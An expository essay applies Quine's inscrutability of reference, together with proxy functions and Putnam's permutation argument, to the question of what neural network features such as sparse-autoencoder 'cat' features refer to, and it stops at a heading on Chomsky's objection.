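# Quine's inscrutability of reference and what neural network features refer to

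## What did Quine argue, and what is a neural network feature?

In the philosophy of language, the inscrutability of reference is the thesis that no fact settles which objects a word refers to, even if we know exactly when every sentence containing the word is true. The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) argued for it in the second chapter of *Word and Object* (1960) with a story about a linguist, a stranger and a rabbit.

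People who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. They find patterns of activity in an image classifier or a language model that appear when the input concerns cats, and they conclude that these patterns represent cats. Unlike Quine's linguist, who could only watch speakers and ask them questions, a researcher with a copy of a network can record every number in it during a computation, change any of those numbers and run the computation again. Whether this access settles what a pattern refers to depends on why Quine thought reference was inscrutable.

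### Radical translation

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned, with no interpreter, related language or shared culture to help. He called this task radical translation. The linguist's only data are the events around a speaker and the speaker's observable behaviour, including speech.

A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist notes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. The linguist can't test this guess well by waiting for further remarks, because the speaker volunteers only one sentence at a time. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The linguist would never learn from the speaker's remarks alone that whenever the speaker said "Rabbit", they would also have accepted "Animal". So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and note whether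 the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

The linguist must first recognise the speaker's words for yes and no. Quine imagined two frequent responses, "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist repeats the speaker's spontaneous remarks back. If the speaker mostly answers "Evet", it probably means yes. This is also a guess, and the linguist may drop it if later work goes badly.

Quine used assent and dissent to define a technical substitute for meaning, which he called stimulus meaning. It concerns stimulations, such as the changing pattern of light on the eye over a short period, rather than rabbits, because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same assent as a real one, and a real rabbit in bad light might prompt none. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, if there is another stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent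 from the sentence after *s′* and then assent when asked again after *s*. The change from dissent to assent shows that *s* prompted the assent. By contrast, someone who believes that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence saying so, whatever they see. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" in the definition gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the affirmative and the negative. Some stimulations, such as a bad glimpse, belong to neither.

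The linguist can now test the guess that the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to "Gavagai" are the same ones that would prompt the linguist to assent to "Rabbit", and likewise for dissent. In practice the match will be imperfect, because background knowledge also affects assent. In Quine's example, a speaker who knows that a local fly accompanies rabbits may assent to "Gavagai" on seeing the fly hover over a movement in the grass, while the linguist would see no reason to assent. Quine found no principled line between what the speaker understands by "Gavagai" and what the speaker happens to know about rabbits. But his main argument does not need one, and it is strongest if the two sentences match perfectly.

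### From the sentence to the word

So far "Gavagai" has been a complete one-word sentence, closer to "There's a rabbit" than to the noun "rabbit". Quine kept the capital letter for the sentence and wrote "gavagai" for the noun, if there is one. A dictionary needs the noun. The obvious step is to infer that since the sentences match, "gavagai" applies to rabbits. Quine denied that this follows, because the noun could apply to any of these things and leave the stimulus meaning of the sentence exactly as it was:

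- an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear or a leg still attached to the animal;
- a rabbit stage, that is, a brief temporal segment of a rabbit's life;
- the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object of which each rabbit is one piece;
- rabbithood, an abstract universal that shows itself wherever there is a rabbit.

"Gavagai" may not name a thing at all. It could mean "It is rabbiting", which would work like "It is raining", a sentence that reports rain without picking out an object that does the raining.

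Pointing does not settle the matter, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part of a rabbit, the present stage of a rabbit, a portion of the rabbit fusion and a place where rabbithood is present. Pointing at the ear has the same problem. To separate the candidates, the linguist would have to ask a question such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?", which requires a translation for "the same". The same answers from the speaker will suggest that gavagais are rabbits if a certain local expression is translated as "are the same", but that they are rabbit stages if it is translated as "are stages of the same animal". Quine held that a linguist could adjust the translation of identity, plurals and pronouns together so that any of the candidates would still fit the speaker's answers. Much of the later debate concerns whether such adjustments work across a whole language.

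### Four problems that look alike

Several different problems can make it hard to know what a word or an internal state means, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one of them for an answer to Quine.

Ordinary uncertainty comes from too little data. After ten sightings of white rabbits, the linguist cannot tell whether "Gavagai" means "Rabbit", "White" or "Animal". Checking whether speakers also use it for a brown rabbit or a white hen would help. Quine regarded the translation of "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, as a genuine hypothesis that further observation could support or overturn.

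The disjunction problem comes from the philosophy of mind, where Jerry Fodor made it well known in the 1980s. Suppose a state of an animal's brain becomes active when a cat is near, and occasionally when a small fox crosses the garden at dusk. The state might mean "cat", in which case the fox causes an error, or "cat or small fox at dusk", in which case there is no error. Observing more activations won't settle which it means, because the two readings differ only in which activations are correct. Quine's problem concerns the choice between readings such as "cat" and "undetached cat part". When the fox crosses the garden, neither a cat nor an undetached cat part is there, so the activation is an error on both readings. A good theory of error could therefore solve the disjunction problem completely without solving Quine's.

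Indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had thought this doctrine rested on the rabbit story, and gave a separate argument for it. Suppose that two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other but agree with every possible observation. A linguist who has correctly translated all of a foreign physicist's observation reports may still be free to interpret the physicist as believing A or as believing B. Questioning the physicist would not help, because the answers would also need translating and would fit either interpretation. How much indeterminacy follows depends on how much of physics one thinks observation leaves open. A reader who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative theories need accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories. Quine himself thought that observation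 leaves open even ordinary claims about ordinary objects.

The inscrutability of reference concerns terms, and "gavagai" illustrates only this. As sentences, "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" are interchangeable, since the same stimulations prompt assent to all three. The translation of the sentence is therefore as firm as induction can make it, but the reference of the noun is not settled. Quine also gave an example from Japanese, where the phrase for "five oxen" consists of a numeral, a classifier for animals and a word for ox. On one analysis, the last word applies to each ox, as "ox" does in English. On another, it is a mass term like "cattle", and the classifier functions like "head of" in "five head of cattle". Both analyses give the whole phrase the same translation.

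Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, thought this example too easy, since it relies on a grammatical device that Japanese has and English lacks. Quine meant the thesis to hold even between neighbours who share a language. Philosophers also disagree about whether inscrutability of reference implies indeterminacy of translation. Quine held that terms could be inscrutable without sentences being indeterminate. Calvo Garzon reports that Robert Kirk, writing in 1986, argued that the implication holds and used it against Quine, since inscrutability must then be false if translation is determinate. Calvo Garzon points out that anyone already convinced that terms are inscrutable could use the same implication to conclude that translation is indeterminate.

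### No fact to find

Quine concluded that "gavagai" has no determinate reference, so no extra skill or instrument could help the linguist find one. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this conclusion as constitutive and not epistemological, meaning that it is about reference itself rather than the limits of the linguist's knowledge.

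Quine needed a further premise to get from "no evidence could decide" to "there is no fact", since the world might contain facts that leave no evidence. He drew it from his physicalism, which held that there are facts about a subject only if the physical facts determine them, as the average kinetic energy of molecules determines temperature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the physical facts relevant to meaning to be a speaker's dispositions to observable behaviour. If those dispositions fit rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts equally well, no other fact could make one of them the right answer.

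A critic can dispute the claim that the dispositions fit all the candidates equally well. Gareth Evans in 1975 and Fodor in 1993 offered counterexamples to it, which Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, lists among the main challenges to Quine. A critic can also reject the restriction to behaviour and bring in other physical facts, above all facts about what happens inside the speaker. Quine deliberately excluded these from stimulus meaning because language is a public practice, and he wanted a notion of meaning that didn't depend on each speaker's private neural wiring. The restriction matters little in practice for human beings, since nobody can record a whole brain at work, but it matters a great deal for artificial neural networks, whose internal activity can be recorded in full.

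### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, whether an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. In the simplest design, the unit that produces a single number is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a simple function *φ*:

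*a* = *φ*(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *b*)

A common choice of *φ* replaces negative totals with zero. The result *a* is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network does its task well, such as naming the objects in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes in a rule for cats. If the network handles cats well, the weights that let it do so are a by-product of training.

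Researchers at first hoped to interpret networks one neuron at a time. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons respond to attributes such as redness or a vertical edge. But some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Chris Olah and colleagues described one in 2020 that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. One could invent a single content that covers all of these, but many researchers now suspect that the single neuron is the wrong unit to interpret.

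Researchers look at directions instead of individual neurons. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. Take a toy layer of three neurons with activations (2, 0, 1), and the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, which measures how strongly the layer is active along that direction. This measure can draw on several neurons at once, and each neuron can contribute to many directions. At most three directions in a three-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another. But a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if they need only be *almost* at right angles, so that activity along one barely affects the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent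 more things than they have neurons. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would then be one that contributes to both a cat direction and a car direction.

The directions do not come marked, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes a list of activations *x* and computes a longer list *z* of *m* numbers, none of them negative. Its decoder then tries to rebuild *x* as a weighted sum of *m* learned directions *d₁*, …, *dₘ*, each of length one, plus a constant *c*:

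*x̂* = *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *zₘdₘ* + *c*

In a standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large sample of activations:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z₁* + *z₂* + … + *zₘ*)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which makes most of the *z* values zero for any given input. The constant *λ* sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The result is a dictionary of *m* elements, each with its own direction, and only a few are active at a time.

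A feature is a unit of a network's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for something. It may be a neuron, a direction or an element of a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. Different methods and settings divide the same network into different features. Suppose a sparse autoencoder, trained on a network that handles both images and text, yields an element that is active when the input concerns a cat. Photographs of tabbies activate it, and so do the word "kitten" and a forum post about a pet that will not eat. A researcher looks through these inputs and labels the element "cat". No part of the training formula is specific to cats, and the label comes from the researcher, much as "Rabbit" came from the linguist in Quine's example.

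### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has a second use, which can cause confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies the philosophy of cognitive science to this research, collects examples from two influential papers. Features are sometimes things inside the network that weights connect, and sometimes things outside it that neurons recognise, such as the heads of dogs. The essay proposes separating a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For the cat feature, the vehicle is activity along a particular direction, which a researcher can write down as a list of numbers, and the content, on the standard reading, is cats.

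Researchers study both the vehicles of representation in neural networks and their contents. They ask about vehicles when they test whether single neurons or directions carry information about cats. Asking whether a network represents dogs, or only fluffy-looking things, is a question about contents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and they note that philosophers have looked for the answer in a state's causes, effects, history and relations to other states.

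Their alternatives are easier to tell apart than Quine's. A porcelain cat is cat-shaped but is not a cat, so an experimenter can show one to the network. If the feature becomes active, the disjunction problem arises, since the activation may be an error or may be correct, but the candidates at least differ over this case. No image can separate a cat from an undetached cat part, a cat stage or an instance of cathood, because these are present exactly when a cat is. One can define a counterpart of stimulus meaning for the feature as the set of inputs that would raise its activation above a chosen threshold, paired with the set that would not. A researcher can compute where any input falls instead of having to question a speaker, but the result will be the same whether the feature refers to cats, undetached cat parts, cat stages or instances of cathood.

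Quine's argument may not apply to features, however, because it concerns terms, and a feature that activates in the presence of cats might be less like the noun "cat" than like the whole sentence "There's a cat" or "It is catting". If so, the feature does not refer to any objects, and there is no question of whether it refers to cats or cat parts. Williams and colleagues take up a related warning from the philosopher David Chalmers that talk of "features" obscures the difference between representing an object or a property and representing an entire fact. To treat the cat feature as a term, one needs evidence that the network uses it like one, for example by combining it with other features to represent a black cat, two cats, or the same cat seen again.

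The central question is whether seeing the vehicle is enough to fix the content. A researcher may know the cat feature exactly, along with every weight that leads into and out of it. Quine expected little from this kind of knowledge. The trouble, he wrote in 1970, "is not one of hidden facts" that brain physiology might uncover. He accepted that every genuine difference between mental states might have its own physical mechanism, but not that every difference people can put into words must have one. He was writing about the translation of sentences, and about brains that nobody could record in full or edit at will.

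## How can cats, cat parts and cat time-slices all fit the evidence?

To get the simplest evidence about what the cat feature refers to, a researcher runs a large set of images through the network and records how active the feature is for each one. The researcher then looks for a description that matches the pattern. Two alternatives to "cats" are undetached cat parts and cat time-slices, which are stages of a cat that last only an instant.

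### One activation record, three readings

A photograph of a tabby on a wall contains a cat, many undetached cat parts and a cat time-slice. If only a tail sticks out from behind a curtain, the photograph still contains a cat, mostly hidden, along with a part and a slice of it. A photograph of shed fur on a sofa contains none of the three, because the fur is a detached cat part. No image can contain one of the three without the others, because of what undetached parts and time-slices are.

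Suppose the researcher tests the feature on 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a cat. The feature is active for 95 of those and for 5 others. The label "cat" is then correct for 95% of the activations, and the activations catch 95% of the cats. The label "undetached cat part" earns exactly the same marks, because the images that contain an undetached cat part are the same 100. In general, let *c*(*x*) be 1 if image *x* contains a cat and 0 if it does not, and define *p*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) in the same way for undetached parts and time-slices. Then

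*c*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every image *x*,

so any score that compares the activations with one of these functions gives the same result for all three. A larger test set would not help, since the equality also holds for images that nobody has collected yet.

We also can't use activation strength to determine whether a feature responds to cats or to cat parts. A feature may respond more strongly as more of the cat comes into view. This could be because more parts are visible or, on the standard reading, because a view of the whole animal leaves less doubt that there is a cat than a glimpse of the tail does.

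Research on how children learn words often cites Quine's rabbit story. Quine was less concerned that a word might have too many possible meanings to check than that some of them always apply to the same stimuli as the true one. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) points out that he never explicitly said the number of possible meanings was infinite.

### A network that counts

Suppose the network also counts cats, and outputs "2" for a photograph of two cats. The photograph contains far more than two undetached cat parts, since the legs alone number eight. If "2" means that there are two of whatever the feature refers to, the output is right if the feature refers to cats and wrong if it refers to cat parts.

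The same photograph is consistent with time-slices, because two cats at one instant make two slices. But a video is evidence against them. If one cat sits in front of a camera for ten seconds at 25 frames a second, the network receives 250 frames, each showing the cat at a different instant, and still outputs "1" rather than "250".

Both tests assume that the numerals mean what they seem to mean. Quine's reply was to reinterpret them as well. Calvo Garzon spells this out with an example adapted from the philosopher Christopher Hookway, in which a speaker looks at two rabbits and says "Dos gavagai". The same moves work for the counting network:

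| | Standard reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output "2" | there are two | there are two animals composed of |
| Cat feature | cats | undetached cat parts |
| Both together | there are two cats | there are two animals composed of undetached cat parts |

An animal composed of cat parts is a cat, so the two entries in the bottom row are true of the same scenes. This is a compensating reinterpretation, because the change to the numeral makes up for the change to the feature. The word "animals" is essential because, as Calvo Garzon notes, "There are two undetached rabbit parts" could be true of two parts of a single rabbit. If the network also accepts questions, then "How many cats are there?" has to become "Of how many animals are there undetached cat parts?" For the video, "1" can mean that all the slices belong to one animal.

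On the rival reading, the numeral refers to whole animals instead of the cat feature doing so. Someone who adopts this reading can agree that the photograph contains two cats and a great many cat parts, and disagrees with the standard view only about which piece of the network refers to cats and which to cat parts.

Hookway noticed that the new rule for "2" fails for things that aren't animals. Suppose the network also has a rose feature and outputs "2" when it is shown two roses. If the rose feature refers to undetached rose parts, the rule yields "There are two animals composed of undetached rose parts", which is false. The rule therefore needs separate clauses for animals and plants, so that "2" means "there are two animals composed of" when the cat feature is active and "there are two plants composed of" when the rose feature is active. Stones need another clause, as does every other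 broad kind of thing the network can count. Cats, dogs and rabbits can share one clause because they are all animals.

A more general word such as "wholes" can't replace the list. A cat's head is also a whole made of cat parts, and a pair of cats is too, on a generous view of wholes. The rule has to specify which wholes to count, which differ for cats, roses and stones. Calvo Garzon's version has a clause for every kind. Hookway's own version needs only two clauses because it applies the rival reading to rabbits and counts everything else in the standard way, but it makes rabbits an unexplained exception.

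Both rules fit every output the network gives. This leaves open whether their clumsiness is a reason to think them false. Gareth Evans also argued that compounds such as "white rabbit" raise problems that no adjustment to counting can solve.

### Proxy functions

So far, a defender of the rivals has had to find a new adjustment each time a critic finds a new kind of output. Quine later gave a general argument that works for any language with names and predicates. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it his favourite argument for inscrutability.

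A proxy function *f* assigns to each object *x* another object, *f*(*x*), as its proxy. Different objects always have different proxies, and for any object one can specify what its proxy is. To reinterpret a language with *f*, change what its words apply to:

- a name that referred to *a* now refers to *f*(*a*);
- a predicate that was true of certain objects is now true of their proxies and of nothing else;
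- a relation that held between *x* and *y* now holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*);
- "all" and "some" now range over the proxies.

"Not", "and", "or" and "is identical to" keep their usual meanings.

Every sentence keeps its truth value on the new reading. A simple sentence of the form "*a* is *F*" is now true exactly when *f*(*a*) is the proxy of an *F*. If *a* is an *F*, then *f*(*a*) is the proxy of one. Conversely, if *f*(*a*) is the proxy of some *F*, *b*, then *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). Since different objects never share a proxy, *a* = *b*, so *a* is an *F*. The same reasoning covers relations and identity. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, which have not changed. An object makes "Something is *F*" true on the old reading exactly when its proxy makes the sentence true on the new one. Repeating these steps extends the result to sentences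 of any length.

This happens even in a world with only three objects: a cat called Tibbles, a dog called Rex and a mat. Tibbles is on the mat. The function *f* maps Tibbles to Rex, Rex to the mat, and the mat to Tibbles.

| Expression | Standard reading | Reading under *f* |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | Tibbles |
| "is a cat" | true of Tibbles | true of Rex |
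| "is an animal" | true of Tibbles and Rex | true of Rex and the mat |
| "is on" | Tibbles is on the mat | Rex "is on" Tibbles |

"Tibbles is a cat" is true on both the standard reading and the new one, because on the new reading "Tibbles" refers to Rex and "is a cat" is true of Rex. "Rex is a cat" is false on both readings, because "Rex" now refers to the mat and "is a cat" is not true of the mat. "Tibbles is on the mat" is still true, because "Tibbles" now refers to Rex, "the mat" refers to Tibbles, and the reinterpreted relation holds between Rex and Tibbles in that order. "Every cat is an animal" is also still true, because "is a cat" is now true only of Rex, and "is an animal" is true of Rex too.

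The proxies can be much stranger. In *Is Everything a Set?*, Kemp (2017) gives the example of mapping each physical object to its complement, which is everything in space and time except that object. "Cat" then applies to every object that consists of the universe minus one cat. Kemp stresses that such a mapping need not add anything to the world or remove anything from it, since a theory that recognises both cats and their complements already contains all the proxies. Quine also considered replacing each body with a set of numbers that give the coordinates of the region it occupies, so that "cat" would apply to certain sets.

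Counting caused trouble for cat parts because one cat has many parts, but it causes none for proxy functions. "There are exactly two cats" means that there is a cat *x* and a cat *y*, that *x* is not identical to *y*, and that every cat is either *x* or *y*. The proof already covers all of those expressions. Two objects of any kind have two complements, so "2" can keep its ordinary meaning and needs no separate clauses.

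Reynolds doubts that a proxy reading fits the evidence as well as Quine supposed. A proxy function might map London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. "London is foggy" is then read as "The proxy of London is the proxy of something foggy". If a speaker got strong evidence that Everest had never existed, they might still assent to "London is foggy" on a foggy day, but they would no longer assent to the longer sentence, because London would seem to have no proxy. The longer sentence also implies things that the shorter one doesn't, such as that London has a proxy. So the two sentences are not equally good translations, although they have the same truth value.

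Reynolds credits Alexander George with the possible reply that the extra inferences can't be evidence about reference, because they would appear even if *f* mapped every object to itself and so changed no reference. Reynolds answers that the mismatch still blocks Quine's argument, because Quine had treated evidence for translation and evidence for reference as the same thing. This is a fair criticism of how Quine argued, but it doesn't undermine the proof about truth values. It also seems less troubling for a network, because the cat feature can have a proxy reading without the network processing the long sentence that describes that reading.

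The proof shows that the truth values of sentences don't determine what their words refer to. That makes reference inscrutable only if nothing else determines it. Kemp writes that Quine never seriously considered whether the ordinary notion of reference might involve further constraints, such as a causal link between a word and what it refers to. Anyone who thinks reference involves such a constraint can accept the proof and still hold that "cat" refers to cats.

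### Putnam's permutation argument

The function in the three-object example is a permutation, so it only rearranges the existing objects. Hilary Putnam built an argument on permutations in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, states the theorem behind it in terms of models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of referents to the theory's words, that makes the theory true. Apart from trivial cases, any theory with one model has others with the same structure but different referents for the words. Adding sentences to the theory cannot single out the intended model, because every sentence has the same truth value in all of these models.

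A critic might object that a reading has to be right about possible situations as well as actual ones. Putnam had an answer to this. Consider the sentence "A cat is on a mat", and reinterpret "cat" and "mat" according to the situation:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual referents.
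- If no cat is on a mat, they refer to things of which none is on any other.

"On" keeps its ordinary meaning throughout. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as the original, but in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries. Putnam also proved that one can construct such reinterpretations in general. His result matters for neural networks because researchers can generate images of any arrangement of cats, mats and cherries, as well as use photographs of real scenes, and a reinterpretation of this kind will fit the network's responses to all of them.

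Azzouni notes that Putnam always began with the constraints that might fix reference, which he called operational and theoretical. Operational constraints tie sentences to observations and measurements, and theoretical constraints require certain sentences to be true. A permuted reading meets both because it doesn't change the truth value of any sentence, including those that report observations.

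Putnam argued against metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of objects that do not depend on our minds, and that truth is a correspondence between words and those objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* summarises his argument as forcing realists to accept either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that a perfectly determinate word like "cat" is massively indeterminate. Putnam found both options absurd and rejected realism, whereas Quine accepted the indeterminacy. Putnam thought there is no further question, for someone using a language, of how to select its interpretation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* quotes his remark that "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can". David Lewis, in *Putnam's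 Paradox* (1984), defended realism by arguing that some groupings of things are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for reference.

### How the proof differs from the rabbit cases

Undetached cat parts and cat time-slices need no arbitrary mapping, because they are present wherever and whenever the cat is. Light that reaches a camera from the cat also comes from a cat part and a cat time-slice, so requiring a feature to refer to something that causes it to activate does not easily exclude them. Counting is a more promising objection, because one cat has many parts and many time-slices. Each test of counting or identity requires another adjustment to these interpretations, which may or may not succeed.

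By contrast, the proof guarantees that Mount Everest and cherries will pass every test of counting, identity and logic. But they are easy to exclude if causes matter, since a cherry in an orchard has no effect on a camera pointed at a cat. A theory of reference that requires a causal connection could therefore rule out most proxy functions but do almost nothing to resolve the original rabbit example.

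Some mappings have the advantages of both. Let *f* swap each living cat with its head and leave everything else alone. "Cat" now applies to the heads of living cats, and "black" applies to the head of each black cat. Each cat has one head, so the counts stay correct without any change to the numerals, and the head is always close to the cat. The critic's best remaining objection is that this is a needlessly roundabout description of a network that recognises cats.

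### What the proof assumes about a network

The proof is about languages, so applying it to a network requires counterparts of names, predicates and sentences. It is not obvious that features supply them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses "feature" for properties of the input that neurons respond to, but acknowledges that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. If the cat feature is a property of the input, it works like a predicate that is true of whole images, not of the animals in them. The standard reading is that it is true of images containing cats, and the rival reading is that it is true of images containing undetached cat parts. Since these are the same images, the choice between cats and cat parts is no longer a choice between referents. One could still define a proxy function, but it would have to replace images with other images.

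As a first approximation, Williams and colleagues describe a feature as corresponding to an external condition that the network uses in a task. If the condition is simply that a cat is present, the feature works like the one-word sentence "Gavagai" and has no parts whose reference could be reinterpreted.

A network would come closer to having terms and predicates if it kept track of which properties belong to which things. An image of a black cat on a white sofa and an image of a white cat on a black sofa could both activate the same four features, for black, white, cat and sofa. To tell the images apart, the network must also represent which color belongs to which object. Names and grammar convey this in a sentence, but a list of active features doesn't, and neither does the sum of their directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats "cat" and "car" as two features and their sum as a mixture,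 and such a mixture doesn't distinguish a cat on a car from a car next to a cat.

Compensating reinterpretation requires weaker assumptions than the general proof. In the counting network, the numeral and the cat feature need only produce an output together that is right or wrong, with each making its own contribution. So a researcher who doubts that networks have anything like a grammar may still have to deal with the reinterpretation "two animals composed of undetached cat parts".

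The proxy argument applies to activations even though they come in degrees, while sentences are true or false. Suppose a network treats each object *x* in a scene as a cat to some degree *d*(*x*), perhaps 0.9 for Tibbles and 0.2 for Rex. We can give each proxy *f*(*x*) the same degree as the original object, so that *d\**(*f*(*x*)) = *d*(*x*). Any calculation that uses only these degrees will then give the same result on both readings.

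Button explains that the permutation theorem produces an unintended model from a model that one already has. If a network's features refer to things, the theorem supplies rival assignments of referents, but it can't show that the features refer at all. The words that the network prints can't show this either. The theorem applies to a language model's English sentences as it does to anybody's English, but a feature that helps to cause a sentence about cats need not work like the word "cat".

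### Wolves and snow

A network can also seem to represent one thing while responding to another, which is easy to confuse with Quine's problem. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, reports a well-known example from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues. If all the wolves in a classifier's training photographs are standing in snow, the classifier may learn to label snowy landscapes as wolves. Demichelis regards this as a case of the inscrutability of reference. On this account, the system, like Quine's linguist, cannot tell whether "wolf" refers to the animal or the snow.

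Four photographs are enough to tell these readings apart:

| Photograph | Wolf? | Snow? | Undetached wolf part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | yes | yes | yes |
| Wolf on grass | yes | no | yes |
| Husky in snow | no | yes | no |
| Empty meadow | no | no | no |

If the classifier answers "wolf" for the husky in snow and not for the wolf on grass, it is responding to snow, and more varied training photographs could correct it. But the columns for wolves and undetached wolf parts are identical, and adding more rows would never make them differ. Demichelis comes close to this point in writing that the system may keep confusing wolves with snow if nothing else indicates otherwise, but in Quine's cases no further evidence could distinguish the candidate referents.

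Demichelis's list of things that "gavagai" might designate includes the rabbit's ears, its whiskers, its whole head and the animal in a specific position, but observation can rule some of these out. A linguist can rule out the specific position by waiting for the rabbit to move, and visible ears by finding a rabbit whose ears are hidden. Quine's candidate was any undetached rabbit part, which a linguist can't rule out in this way because every rabbit has such parts. Demichelis also mentions an image generator that kept adding a human arm when asked for a dumbbell, because every dumbbell in its training photographs was in somebody's hand. One can demonstrate this mistake too, by pointing to a dumbbell that nobody is holding.

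"Wolf" and "snow" would differ in stimulus meaning even if wolves and snow always occurred together, since someone could paint a wolf on grass. Quine discussed a similar case in *Word and Object*, involving an American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. All Indian nickels are buffalo nickels, but a novice who came across a coin with the usual head and a different reverse might conclude that there were two kinds of Indian nickel. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" therefore differ in stimulus meaning for the novice, even if nobody ever makes such a coin.

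Ordinary mismatches like this are a serious problem for anyone who labels features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), whose title describes such a mismatch, argues that the features in prominent interpretability demonstrations may not be representative of features in general. A researcher who has seen only examples that fit a label may trust it too readily. The remedy is to test the feature on more varied inputs.

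Demichelis also draws an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which a photograph of a wolf on grass does not answer. Any rule for applying a word needs interpreting, and so does any rule for interpreting it, so Demichelis concludes that no list of criteria could fully explain why a system calls one animal a cat and another a dog. A finite set of examples certainly fits more than one rule. After testing the classifier on a wolf on grass, we can still ask whether it responds only to wolves outdoors, and after a wolf in a kitchen, whether it responds only to wolves in daylight. A further photograph could refute each of these alternatives, although nobody will ever take all the photographs. But no photograph could show that the classifier responds to wolves rather than to undetached wolf parts, because every photograph of a wolf is also a photograph of an undetached wolf part.

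## Does access to the internals settle what behaviour leaves open?

If behaviour can't show whether a cat feature refers to cats or to undetached cat parts, experiments on the network's internals might. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a 2023 summary of early work with sparse autoencoders, compares such research with neuroscience but notes that, in an artificial network, researchers can silence or stimulate any neuron and test the network's response to any input.

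### Quine on physical facts

Quine thought that looking inside would not help. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), he compared the ordinary view of meaning to a museum in which meanings are the exhibits and words are the labels, so switching languages changes the labels. He objected above all to the assumption that a speaker's meanings are fixed in the mind beyond what is implicit in the speaker's dispositions to behave. A dictionary of network features, each with an English label, looks a lot like this museum.

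Quine did not expect facts about the brain to settle the question either. If two translations of the foreign physicist work equally well, he doubted that it even means anything to ask which theory the physicist really believes. He stated the general claim most fully in "Things and Their Place in Theories", an essay in his book *Theories and Things* (1981). When he wrote that there is no fact of the matter between two translation manuals, he meant that both are compatible with exactly the same states and relations of all the elementary particles. Even a complete physical description of the speaker, including the brain, would therefore not show which manual is correct.

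This claim is much stronger than the claim that behaviour favours neither, so it needs support. Suppose Quine's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits and Smith's refers to cabbages. If reference is a real relation between words and things, we would expect some physical, physiological or behavioural difference between Quine and Smith to account for this. Alexander George explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) that, for Quine, saying Smith's "rabbit" refers to rabbits means only that some translation scheme pairs it with our word "rabbit" and fits everything we could observe Smith do. If another scheme pairs it with "cabbage" and fits equally well, it is also correct to say that Smith's word refers to cabbages, and no difference between Quine and Smith is needed to explain it.

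On this view, what goes on in Smith's head matters to reference only through its effects on what Smith would say and do. The same would hold for a network. Recording its activations might help a researcher predict its outputs, but could not reveal a fact about reference that the outputs left open. Yoes points out that Quine's behaviourism is one way of applying physics to language, and nobody has proved it is the only way. Quine's results depend on that choice. A researcher who tries to read content from activations and weights is applying physics to language in a different way, and whether that succeeds depends on what the experiments can distinguish.

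### Chomsky's objection

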